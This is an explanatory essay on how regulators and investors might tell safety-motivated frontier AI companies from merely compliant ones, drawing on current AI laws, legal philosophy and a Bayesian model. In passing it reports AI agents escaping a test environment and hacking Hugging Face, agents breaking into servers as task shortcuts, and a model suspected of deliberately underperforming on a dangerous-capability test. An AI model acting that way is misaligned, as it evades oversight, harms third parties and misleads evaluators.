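# Telling safety-motivated AI companies from companies that merely comply

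## What is being judged, and under which rules

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, test them for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and monitor how they behave in use. California and the European Union now require some of this work by law, and New York's requirements begin on 1 January 2027. When companies can be penalized for skipping a precaution, they all have a selfish reason to take it, so taking it is weaker evidence that a company cares about safety for its own sake. Regulators, investors and the public may still want to know whether a company does, because its own concern for safety matters most in situations no rule covers.

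Aldmoor and Brayfield are two invented companies that have each trained a new model. Each spends six weeks testing whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, break into computer networks or slip out of its developers' control. They run the same tests and get the same scores. Aldmoor's managers run the tests because they fear what the model might do, while Brayfield's run them because skipping them could bring a fine. One score falls just short of the level at which both companies' policies require extra safeguards, and an engineer at each company suspects the model of deliberately underperforming. No rule requires another run, but Aldmoor delays its release by three weeks to find out whether the suspicion is right, while Brayfield files the score and releases its model.

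An outsider sees two compliant reports and two release dates three weeks apart, and a three-week delay has many ordinary explanations. The more revealing differences are in the minutes of the meeting about the odd score, what the engineer would tell a friend, and what each company did before the law existed. Most of this evidence is internal, and Brayfield could stage some of it if its managers knew that somebody was looking.

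### Compliance, motive and safety culture

Compliance means following a rule, and an inspector can verify it without knowing the company's motives. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, the company writes part of the rule itself. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and handles catastrophic risk. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation nonprofit METR, explains that the framework's commitments are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company can therefore lower its risk of breaking the rule by promising less.

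A company's motive is its reason for taking a precaution. A safety-motivated company would take the precaution even without any penalty, liability or reward, while a merely compliant one takes it only because skipping it would leave the company worse off. Each label applies to one precaution at a time, so the same company can be safety-motivated in its precautions against biological weapons and merely compliant in its paperwork.

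Safety culture is the shared habits, assumptions and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger when no rule settles the matter. It overlaps with motive but is distinct from it. Well-meaning directors can have staff who have learned to keep bad news to themselves, and a company that cares only about fines may employ engineers who stay late to investigate a strange result.

Officials already argue in these terms. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, and Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed an "internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The legal claims, unfair competition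 and public nuisance, concern what the company said and did, which Bonta attributes to its culture. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

It is less clear than Bonta's sentence suggests whether a company can have a motive, because a company has no mind. It acts through procedures that turn disagreements among its people into decisions.

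One reading treats the leaders' reasons as the company's motive, though the two can differ. People ordinarily speak of a company's motive this way, and some litigation takes the same approach. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a survey of liability for AI agents by the law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. But leaders leave, and while they stay they have mixed reasons that they may not know themselves. A chief executive who sincerely fears a catastrophe can also run a company that settles every dispute in favor of the sales schedule.

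Another reading looks for the motive in the organisation's decision rules: who may stop a release, whose budget pays when a test overruns, and what a manager's bonus rewards. These rules outlast any one leader and leave documents behind, but they are weaker evidence of motive now that regulation dictates some of them. Companies can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing and following the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories commit to maintaining channels for raising concerns and to keeping their risk staff independent and properly resourced, so Brayfield would have all of that too.

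The remaining possibility is to ask what the company would do if the penalty vanished. This is the best working test because it directly addresses the cases that worry an assessor and requires no theory of corporate minds. Leaders' reasons and internal decision rules are still evidence of what the company would do.

This test has its own difficulties. Nobody can directly observe what a company would do without the penalty while the penalty stands. Some precautions also serve the company's own interests. A company would protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, even if no law required it, because they are among its most valuable property. The test is therefore most informative about precautions that mainly benefit outsiders. The result also depends on whether the penalty is removed for one company or for the whole industry. If every rival stopped testing at once,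 Aldmoor might stop too under competitive pressure, and we would learn more about the market than about Aldmoor. It is better to ask what one company would do if the penalty were removed for it alone and its rivals behaved as before.

### Whether motives are an assessor's business

AI rules are far from covering every danger, and inspectors are far from seeing every decision. If both conditions were met, Aldmoor and Brayfield would be equally safe, and nobody would need to tell them apart.

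The rules have gaps even as written. SB 53 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, autonomous cyberattacks, serious crimes by AI systems acting alone, and escape from human control. The Code of Practice has a similar list that also includes harmful manipulation. Even for the listed risks, much depends on judgement. Under the Code, the people who evaluate a model should have "adequate" access, time and staff, and a company that wants to find dangers will set a higher bar for "adequate" than one that wants to finish quickly.

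Much of the relevant conduct also happens where no regulator can see it. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state says it does not know the true extent of the violations it alleges. Companies have trouble seeing what their agents do, too. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that agents act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). What a company learns about its agents therefore depends a good deal on how hard it looks, and managers who would rather not know can choose to look less.

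The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the California, New York and Illinois laws, favours mandatory transparency as a starting point on the ground that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. Dickinson Wright notes that hacking statutes, for example, generally require intentional or knowing conduct because their drafters had human intruders in mind. That makes them hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a server as a shortcut to finishing its task, since the company running the agent may not have known.

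An opposing view is that a regulator should judge conduct and outcomes and leave motives alone. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, comes close to it. His principle is "if you break it, you pay for it", and he predicted at a September hearing that companies facing liability would attend more closely to how they train their agents, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. On this view, Brayfield is a success because the fine worked, and its managers' financial motive does not leave the people whom the model might have harmed any less protected.

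There are reasons to judge companies by their conduct rather than their motives. Two companies that did the same thing should face the same sanction, and an official who judges sincerity can favour friends or good talkers. Sincerity also doesn't guarantee competence, since people who fear catastrophe can still misconfigure a test environment.

This is largely right about punishment, but it is less useful for predicting where the next accident will come from. Liability works only when somebody detects a harm, traces it to a company and can make the company pay, and each of those steps can fail. The maximum SB 53 fine for one violation is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which the law's stricter duties begin, while a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. Contracts can also shift liability to customers. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose terms make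 business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A regulator with few inspectors has to choose which companies to visit and whose reports to accept without checking. A reliable sign of motive would help with that choice, but an unreliable one could steer inspectors away from the companies that are best at looking sincere.

### The rules in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and meet the law's other heavier duties. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers.

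New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses nearly the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has opened a registration portal, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315, which adds independent audits, also takes effect at the beginning of 2027.

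The EU AI Act's safety duties apply to companies that have used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which includes a measure on risk culture. Meta declined to sign and has to demonstrate compliance by other means. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that the European Commission would begin enforcement in August 2026.

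The United States has no comparable federal statute. In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that commits them to "robust internal controls", as quoted in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, dismissed the White House's "morally binding" pledge because companies could decide to stop being morally bound. Apart from embarrassment, only the companies' own motives keep them to such a promise.

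Several bills would replace it with penalties, some of them criminal. MeriTalk explains the terms of the Hawley-Murphy bill on AI agents. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The main accounts of the other bills are WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* and a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

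| Bill | Stage | What it would do | Criminal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Announced 1 October 2026 | Make developers liable if they fail to install reasonable safeguards against hacking by agents they knew, or had reason to know, could hack; make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage | Yes, for developers and operators |
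| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Introduced in both houses, September 2026 | Ban superintelligence permanently; pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency sets rules | Up to 20 years in prison |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Require safety assessments, audits and incident reports; let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Possible for non-compliance |
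| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Planned | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (AI designing more capable AI) until federal safeguards exist | For employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards |

Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, and defined superintelligence largely by comparison with human cognitive performance. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria in the bill as introduced include the ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. If the sponsors needed a second attempt at defining superintelligence within weeks, it will also be hard to define in a statute meant to last for years.

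Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, prosecutors would ask what a developer knew about its agents and whether its safeguards were reasonable. The developer's motive would not affect its guilt, so a developer who installed the safeguards for fear of prison would be as innocent as one who worried that an agent might crash a hospital's network.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Trump has resisted new restrictions, and although Democrats won both chambers in November, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on 4 December about which ideas could reach a final text, or about whether federal rules should displace state ones. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress convenes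 in January must be reintroduced.

Whether federal law would displace state law matters for the working test. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors later said that more protective state laws would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Under the stricter version, federal penalties would replace some state penalties, so even then nobody would see how the companies behave with no penalty at all.

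### Who is judging

Regulators can demand documents, and their conclusions have to hold up in court. These regulators include the New York office that will run the RAISE Act, the European AI Office and, in practice, state attorneys general. Their power to compel answers is limited. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, but his office still says the company has not answered its detailed questions.

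Investors can make disclosure a condition of funding, and the sums involved give the largest of them some leverage. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that put AI-related venture capital in California at $366 billion for 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors have a reason to care about safety, since a disaster or a lawsuit could wipe out their stake, but they can't lose more than that stake, and the harm to the public could be greater.

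Members of the public, whether customers, voters or people weighing a job offer, cannot compel companies to disclose evidence, so they rely on published frameworks, company statements and the news. They also need less proof than a court does. A well-sourced account of one safety researcher's resignation may be reason enough for a customer to switch products, though it would be far from enough to win a court case.

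## Why penalties make motives hard to see: the argument from criminal law

Suppose one AI company, Aldmoor, tested its models for dangerous abilities before any law required it, and another, Brayfield, began only when it could be fined for not testing. Before the law, if a company ran such tests, customers could infer something about what its managers cared about. Now that both companies run them, customers can infer less. Legal philosophers have described this effect in people who face criminal punishment, and they disagree about whether the penalty damages good motives or only hides them.

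### Moore's corruption thesis

Thaysen (2020), in *I Would Do Anything for Law (and That's a Problem)*, starts from two premises that most writers on criminal law accept. The first is that making an act a crime gives people a prudential, or self-interested, reason to refrain from it, because they want to avoid punishment. The second is that prudence is the wrong reason to refrain from wrongdoing. A man who would like to pour his waste oil into the river, and holds back only because he might go to prison, does no harm to the people who drink from it, but he earns no moral credit.

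The first premise is hard to deny, since a system of punishment that gave most people no such reason would almost certainly fail. The second is easier to dispute. Utilitarians, who judge conduct by its effects on welfare, would reply that the river is equally clean either way. Thaysen does not say what the right reason is, only that it is not self-interest. It need not be a moral principle, because in close relationships it may simply be concern for the other person.

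The best-known form of the second premise is Immanuel Kant's distinction between conduct that accords with duty and conduct done from duty. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. This accords with duty, but if he does so because a good reputation brings in trade, he does not act from duty, and Kant held that his honesty then has no moral worth.

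The American legal philosopher Michael S. Moore used the two premises to conclude that criminal law corrupts motives. Moore thinks that an act's wrongfulness is always a reason to make it a crime, but he weighs that reason against a presumption of liberty. *On the Liberty of Scoundrels*, Thaysen's doctoral dissertation (2017), explains how the presumption works. It rests on five values: freedom to act, the power to shape one's own character, doing right for the right reason, getting what one prefers, and avoiding the costs of enforcement. For each value, the loss that a ban on a given wrong would cause is multiplied by the importance of what people lose, and the sum of the five products is the case against the ban.

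The corruption thesis concerns one of the five values, doing right for the right reason. Moore argued that "state coercion always renders such decision-making less likely", because the threat of punishment leads many people to act from fear. He complained similarly that under redistributive taxes "the virtue of benevolent giving has become the necessity of paying one's taxes". He did not think this loss was a strong enough reason not to criminalize a serious wrong. Of the five values, he gave that much weight only to the power to shape one's own character.

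Victor Tadros, another philosopher of criminal law, questioned the step from the premises to corruption in his essay *The Wrong and the Free* (2016), and Thaysen took the objection further. A threat gives people an additional reason to refrain without removing the reasons they already had. A woman who never poured oil into the river because people downstream drink from it already had enough reason not to, and those people matter to her just as much after the state adds a prison sentence. Thaysen points out that even Kant seems to agree. According to Kant, ethics teaches only that the thought of duty would be a sufficient motive if nobody enforced the duty from outside. His standard is what the person would do without the threat, which is also the working test for Aldmoor and Brayfield.

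The Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner (2007), in *Prohibiting Immoralities*, offers a different argument for the objection. He accepts that incentives cannot make a person honest, because they appeal to prudence. But a threat coerces people only if it plays a part in their reasoning, so someone who tells the truth because it is the truth is not coerced merely because lying is punished. On his account, a person who tells the truth partly for its own sake and partly to avoid punishment shows both honesty and prudence.

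The objection defeats Moore's inference, but it does not prove that penalties never damage motives. Thaysen himself imagines someone who thinks the state is so unjust that she takes its ban as evidence that the act is permissible, and so stops refraining for the right reason. Experiments in which fines or payments appear to crowd out goodwill are a more serious worry, but they are evidence about psychology, and Moore's two premises do not predict their results.

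### Saints, Compliers and Scoundrels

Thaysen sorts people by how they respond to a particular wrong. Saints refrain from it for the right reason, Compliers refrain out of prudence, and Scoundrels commit it. One person can move between the groups when a penalty arrives:

| What the person is like | Without a penalty | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cares enough about the victims to refrain | Saint: refrains | Saint: refrains |
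| Does not care enough, but fears the punishment | Scoundrel: commits the wrong | Complier: refrains |
| Neither cares enough nor fears the punishment enough | Scoundrel: commits the wrong | Scoundrel: commits the wrong |

Only the people in the middle row change their conduct. They never refrained for the right reason, so the penalty has not removed a good motive. Thaysen even expects that a ban will normally increase the numbers of both Saints and Compliers and leave fewer Scoundrels.

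However, a penalty makes it harder for observers to judge motives. Suppose a hundred households live along the river. Sixty are Saints, who would never pour oil into it because of the harm. Thirty would pour it in unless they feared punishment, and ten do so regardless. If there is no penalty, and no other selfish reason to hold back, only the Saints take their oil to the depot. Once there is a penalty, ninety households go to the depot, and an observer who picks one of them at random has a two-in-three chance of finding Saints. The Saints have not changed, but their neighbours now have reason to wonder about their motives.

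This is the obscuration thesis. In his dissertation, Thaysen states that making a wrong a crime reduces the number of people whom others correctly see as refraining from it for the right reason, because prudence is then always a possible explanation of their conduct. Neighbours who still judge a Saint correctly will probably be less confident in that judgment.

By contrast, we can now infer more about the ten households that still dump their oil. Before the penalty, a household that dumped its oil might have stopped if threatened with prison. Anyone who dumps it now is either undeterred or confident of escaping detection. A penalty therefore makes good conduct less informative and bad conduct more so. Likewise, a company that skipped a compulsory safety test would reveal more about itself than one that skipped the same test when it was optional.

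How much a penalty hides people's motives also depends on what observers believed beforehand. Hardly anyone suspects that a neighbour refrains from murder only for fear of prison, so the law against murder does little to lower the neighbour's standing. Thaysen extends his thesis to the criminalisation of any wrongful conduct. That may be right in principle, but the effect will be largest where observers already had real doubts, as many people do about companies.

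Penalties also make it harder for an agent to know her own motives. A Saint would refrain from crime without the threat of punishment, but Thaysen thinks it naive to suppose that anyone can tell by introspection whether she would. Her conduct when self-interest was weak or absent would be better evidence. Criminal punishment deprives her of that evidence because it always gives her a fairly strong self-interested reason to refrain.

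Social rewards make motives hard to see, as criminal penalties do. People who are kind to others gain favours, invitations and a good name, which makes it hard to tell a true friend from someone who is pleasant out of prudence. Thaysen recalls the folk wisdom that a personal crisis reveals who one's friends are, since befriending someone then brings the least benefit. He finds something regrettable in this difficulty but allows that such rewards may be for the best overall.

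His reasons for regret come from relationships in which motives matter a great deal. He draws on Aristotle, who held that the best kind of friends wish each other well for the other's own sake, and on John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. One of his examples is a law compelling people to bring their spouses flowers. He notes that there are plenty of other objections to such a law, but it would also leave every spouse unsure what the flowers meant.

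*I Would Do Anything for Law (and That's a Problem)* treats obscured motives as a pro tanto reason against criminalizing a wrong, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. They plainly do for assault, since protecting people from attack matters more than knowing why their neighbours leave them alone. Obscured motives matter more when the wrong is minor or the relationship depends on sincerity.

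### What courts ask about motive

Courts seldom have to separate Saints from Compliers, because neither has committed a crime. Even when someone has, traditional doctrine treats intent, but not motive, as relevant to guilt. In 1947 the legal scholar Jerome Hall thought that hardly any part of criminal law was more firmly settled. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen illustrated the distinction with a man who puts a loaded pistol to another's head and fires. He intends to kill, whether his motive is revenge, money or the wish to end a dying man's agony.

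Binder (2002), in *The Rhetoric of Motive and Intent*, traces the doctrine that criminal law should not punish wicked motives to reformers of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, above all Jeremy Bentham. He finds little support for the familiar history in which medieval courts, influenced by the Church, punished such motives and modern law outgrew the habit, and he calls it "a sort of origin myth". Bentham thought that every motive came down to the desire for pleasure or the fear of pain, so none was bad in itself. Even hatred could do good, for instance when it led a victim to testify. He concluded that lawmakers should use people's motives rather than judge them, and threaten punishment so that selfishness would serve the public. On this reading, criminal law exists largely to produce Compliers, and the difficulty of seeing people's motives, which Thaysen regrets, is a by-product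 of its success.

The doctrine's second purpose was to limit the power of judges. When the reformers began writing, courts could still create and define crimes, and a judge who weighed motives was free to punish people for their character. Binder argues that by insisting motive was irrelevant, reformers urged judges to apply fixed rules to conduct and legislatures to write those rules. In *Reynolds v. United States* (1878), the Supreme Court upheld a Mormon's conviction for bigamy even though he believed he would be damned if he did not practise polygamy.

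Not every court followed the doctrine even then. In 1899 a Missouri court overturned the gambling conviction of a man who had joined a game to collect evidence against the other players. The dissenting judge argued that the man had intended to gamble and had done so, and that catching the others was only his motive.

Binder concludes that the doctrine, as lawyers now use it, is either false or empty. If a motive is a desire or purpose, guilt often depends on one. In an example from the philosopher Antony Duff, picking up a dropped wallet is theft if the finder means to keep it but not if he means to return it. Trespass becomes burglary when the intruder plans a further crime. Self-defence and duress excuse people because of their reasons for acting. Lawyers can make the doctrine true by definition if they use "motive" only for purposes that the definition of the offence leaves out, but it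 then gives a legislature no guidance about which purposes to leave out.

Recklessness is a less obvious case, and it matters more for companies. A person is reckless if they knowingly take a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and deciding whether a risk was justifiable requires asking what it was for. Binder points out that a court may judge a police officer who speeds after a suspect very differently from a parolee who speeds away from arrest, even if both endanger other drivers equally. If an AI company were prosecuted for recklessness, the outcome could likewise depend partly on whether the company ran a dangerous agent to test a defence or to beat a rival to market.

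Scholars who want to keep motive out of the definition of crimes usually accept it at sentencing. Hall thought that motives were too varied to codify and that judges should therefore weigh them case by case. Martin Gardner (not John Gardner) would consider motives in defences and sentencing, but he fears that including them in the definition of offences exposes unpopular defendants to punishment for their opinions. Jeremy Horder thinks such definitions are needlessly elaborate.

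Binder objects that all three accept that motive affects blame. He argues that if a bad motive can lengthen a sentence, the legislature should say so in advance and prosecutors should have to prove the motive beyond reasonable doubt, as with other facts that make a crime worse. His position is more consistent than theirs, but it would require prosecutors to prove what people wanted, which is sometimes difficult. Some legal systems face a similar choice with companies, and consider a company's culture either in deciding whether it is guilty or in adjusting its sentence.

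All of these inquiries begin with a suspected offence, so a judge may spend days on why a defendant broke a rule, but no court examines why other people kept it. Criminal procedure therefore produces much evidence about Scoundrels and almost none that would separate a Saint from a Complier. An outsider can expect little help from it in telling Aldmoor from Brayfield, since neither has broken a rule.

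### From people to companies

Thaysen, Tadros and Moore write about people under threat of criminal punishment. Extending their argument to AI companies is an inference, and some parts of the argument apply to companies better than others.

The obscuring effect applies to companies almost unchanged, because they respond to incentives and observers see their conduct but not their reasons. A safety-motivated company corresponds roughly to a Saint, though it need not deserve moral praise. The fines need not be criminal, because any selfish reason to act safely obscures a company's motives. Safety testing can please customers and investors, and attract researchers who would refuse to work for a careless employer. Aldmoor's record from before the law is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, and repealing the law would not make either company's motives plain.

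A company with mixed motives is harder to classify than the three types suggest. Suppose its managers care enough about safety to pay half the cost of a safety evaluation, and pay the other half only because they fear a fine. Without the fine they would not run the evaluation, so the company fails the working test although its concern is real. It would probably still take cheap precautions that no law required, which a company with no concern for safety would skip. This is another reason to judge companies one precaution at a time.

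The argument is weaker for AI companies than for citizens in one respect. Criminal punishment always gives people a fairly strong reason to obey the law, whereas the current AI rules have gaps, modest fines and few inspectors. Companies therefore often make decisions when self-interest gives them little reason to be careful. Aldmoor and Brayfield each faced such a decision when they received the strange test score, and they chose differently. These decisions provide evidence about motives that law-abiding citizens rarely get a chance to produce. There is plenty of it inside AI companies, but outsiders seldom see it.

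The corruption thesis may be more plausible for a company than for a person. A woman who cares about the people downstream still cares when dumping becomes a crime, but a company's concern depends on who does the safety work and how they justify its cost. Once a test is compulsory, managers may move it from the researchers who worried about the danger to a compliance office whose task is to satisfy the regulator. Later managers may know the test only as a legal requirement and cut it if the requirement lapses. This is conjecture, but a company could lose its concern this way without anyone in it coming to care less.

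Companies, too, may misjudge their own motives. Aldmoor's directors may sincerely believe that they would test even if the law didn't require it, but they have little chance to find out while the law is in force. A board that wants to know could look at what its managers did about dangers that no rule covered, and an outsider would want to see the same evidence.

Thaysen's reasons for regretting that penalties obscure motives mostly do not apply to companies. Nobody needs a software supplier to be a true friend, and it is doubtful that a company can have moral worth. Some people within companies do lose out, such as an engineer who stayed late out of real concern but who outsiders now assume was following procedure. That is a pity, but it would not affect a regulator's decision about whether to fine companies that skip tests.

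A more practical reason to know a company's motive is that it helps predict how the company will act when a model behaves strangely and no rule settles what to do. The public depends on the company then, much as people in a crisis depend on their friends. People want to know who their friends are partly because they will someday need help from someone who gains nothing by giving it.

Research on why people obey the law offers some support. In *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?*, Feldman (2025) lists three advantages that scholars attribute to people who comply from inner conviction: they need less monitoring, their compliance is more resilient, and they are more likely to do more than the rule requires. An AI regulator would then need to inspect such a company less often and worry less about a statute lapsing, and the company would be more likely to run tests the law doesn't require.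 But Feldman writes mainly about individuals, so extending these benefits to companies is again an inference.

Feldman is also sceptical of the theory he describes. People usually comply for several reasons at once, outsiders cannot easily observe which one dominates, and researchers disagree about what counts as inner motivation. Psychologists often reserve the term for activities that people find rewarding in themselves, which would exclude almost all safety paperwork. The evidence on whether motivation predicts behaviour is mixed. Feldman and his colleagues built a scale of how readily people accept excuses for breaking rules, and it predicted their stated intention to commit minor offences even after allowing for fear of punishment. But he also cites field experiments by Barak Ariel in which neither letters with moral arguments nor letters threatening penalties significantly improved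 tax reporting. The scale result is more encouraging, but it concerns what people said they would do about existing rules, and an assessor of AI companies most needs to predict what they will do where no rules exist.

Feldman sets the inner state aside and, for practical purposes, counts compliance as internalised when it occurs without monitoring. This approach suits companies well because an assessor does not have to decide whether a company has a mind, and can look instead at decisions the company made when it had no reason to expect an inspection. The assessor still has to find out about those decisions afterwards.

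This is a weak argument against penalties for unsafe AI development. If a fine makes Brayfield test whether its models give help with pathogens, the public is better protected but loses one clue about the managers' motives. That loss is serious only if a regulator takes Brayfield's compliance as proof that it cares about safety and trusts it with decisions that no rule covers. How wrong the regulator would be depends on how many companies test only because of the fine and how many would have tested anyway.

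## How much a fine or a liability rule hides: a worked model

Our model has 100 AI companies, of which 30 are safety-motivated and 70 merely compliant. We made up this split because nobody knows the true one, but it lets us calculate how much a penalty hides. An outsider who knows nothing about a company should put the chance that it is safety-motivated at 30%. This starting estimate is called the prior.

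### One precaution, with and without a penalty

Suppose that no law requires companies to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Of the 30 safety-motivated companies, 90% run the test anyway, and the rest miss it through oversight or lack of staff. Of the 70 merely compliant companies, 20% run it, perhaps because a large customer asked. So 27 safety-motivated companies and 14 merely compliant ones run the test. An outsider who learns that a company ran it should raise the estimated probability that the company is safety-motivated from 30% to 27/41, or about 66%.

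The odds form of Bayes' rule is a quicker way to get the same answer. The prior odds that the company is safety-motivated are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is from a safety-motivated company than from a merely compliant one, here 90/20 = 4.5. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1.93, which convert to a probability of 1.93/(1 + 1.93), or 66%.

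If we add a heavy penalty for skipping the test, safety-motivated companies become a little more careful about deadlines, and 98% of them test. So do 95% of the merely compliant ones. On average, 95.9 companies test and 29.4 of them are safety-motivated, so the estimate is 29.4/95.9, or 31%. The likelihood ratio has dropped to 98/95, or 1.03, so the outsider has learned almost nothing. When different types of company behave alike, economists say they pool rather than separate.

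The table adds a light penalty that persuades half of the merely compliant companies to test.

| Penalty | Safety-motivated companies that test | Merely compliant companies that test | Companies that test, out of 100 | Likelihood ratio of a test | Estimate after a test | Estimate after a skipped test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20% | 41 | 4.5 | 66% | 5% |
| Light | 92% | 50% | 63 | 1.84 | 44% | 6% |
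| Heavy | 98% | 95% | 96 | 1.03 | 31% | 15% |

The falling estimates after a test illustrate Thaysen's obscuration thesis, that penalties make it harder to see who acts well for the right reason. More surprisingly, the last column shows that a company that skips a test under threat of a heavy fine looks better than one that skips a voluntary test. Thaysen's households never dump oil by accident, but companies do miss deadlines, and accidents make up more of the skipped tests when hardly anyone skips on purpose. With these numbers, skipping a compulsory test would be the worse sign only if fewer than one safety-motivated company in 160 missed it by mistake. An assessor should therefore find out how a company came to break a rule before judging its motives.

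When enforcement is weak, testing is stronger evidence that a company is motivated by safety, but fewer companies test. In the model, abolishing the heavy penalty would raise the estimated probability that a company that tests is safety-motivated from 31% to 66%, but 55 fewer companies in every hundred would test.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled a market with the same tension. Some of their AI companies always develop safely, some never do, and others do so only if they see that their regulator has invested in good detection. Under a lax regulator this last group behaves recklessly, so any careful company must be one of the always-safe ones. Under a vigilant regulator the last group also develops safely and looks identical to the always-safe companies. Bova and colleagues wanted the vigilant regulator because they were interested in deterrence. They warn against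 paying private regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, because companies adjust to how hard the regulator is looking. They would pay regulators by default and withhold the money from those who miss unsafe conduct they should have found.

### Reputation as well as fines

The table treats companies' behaviour as given. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, explain where such behaviour might come from by adding reputation to the calculation. The two economists assume that a person does the right thing if

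personal value + incentive + reputation gain ≥ cost.

In the simpler notation of Bénabou and Tirole's 2011 draft of *Laws and Norms*, a person does the right thing if v + y + μ(H − S) ≥ c. Here v is how much the person cares about doing the right thing, y is the reward for doing it or the penalty for not doing it, and c is the cost of doing it. H is the average v of everyone who acts and measures the honour that acting brings. S is the average v of everyone who does not act, so a low S means a heavy stigma. μ is how much the person minds what others think.

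Suppose two AI companies, Aldmoor and Brayfield, are each deciding whether to run a safety test that costs $600,000. Aldmoor cares enough about the danger to value the test at $700,000, while Brayfield values it at $100,000. Either would also gain $200,000 in reputation by testing. Without a fine, Aldmoor tests because its total benefit is $900,000, and Brayfield doesn't because its total is $300,000. If the law then sets a $1 million fine for skipping the test, with a 40% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $400,000. Avoiding it raises Brayfield's benefit from testing to $700,000, so Brayfield tests too.

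But the reputation gain depends on who else is testing. If customers stop being impressed and the gain shrinks to $50,000, Brayfield's total drops to $550,000 and it goes back to skipping the tests. The regulator would have to raise the chance of detection from 40% to 45% to get Brayfield to test again. A fine that leads more companies to test can therefore reduce some of the motivation it was supposed to add to.

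A fine can also strengthen the reputational motive, which depends on the gap between the average concern of those who act and that of those who abstain. The people it draws in care less than those already acting but more than those who still abstain, so their move lowers both averages. Honour falls and stigma deepens, and the motive grows if the abstainers' average falls further. If concern is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and only those above 8 act, the averages are 9 and 4. If a fine leads everyone above 2 to act, they are 6 and 1. The gap is 5 in both cases, so here the fine leaves the reputational motive unchanged.

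Concern is probably not spread evenly. If most people are near the middle and few are at the extremes, the gap is narrowest when acting and abstaining are both common. Bénabou and Tirole call such behaviour "modal". They call acts that only the best people do, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, "admirable". Paying for these acts reduces the honour of acting more than it increases the stigma of abstaining. Acts that all but the worst people do are "respectable". An incentive for these makes the remaining abstainers look even worse, which strengthens the reputational motive.

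The size of the effect depends on how quickly the reputation gain changes as the cutoff, the level of concern at which people start to act, falls. Suppose the gain shrinks by half a unit for each one-unit fall in the cutoff. An extra unit of incentive then lowers the cutoff by only two-thirds of a unit. If the gain instead grows by half a unit, the same incentive lowers the cutoff by two units. The 2011 draft gives Ireland's tax of 33 cents on plastic bags as an example of the stronger response. The tax, combined with an awareness campaign, cut bag use by 94% within weeks, and carrying a plastic bag became socially unacceptable.

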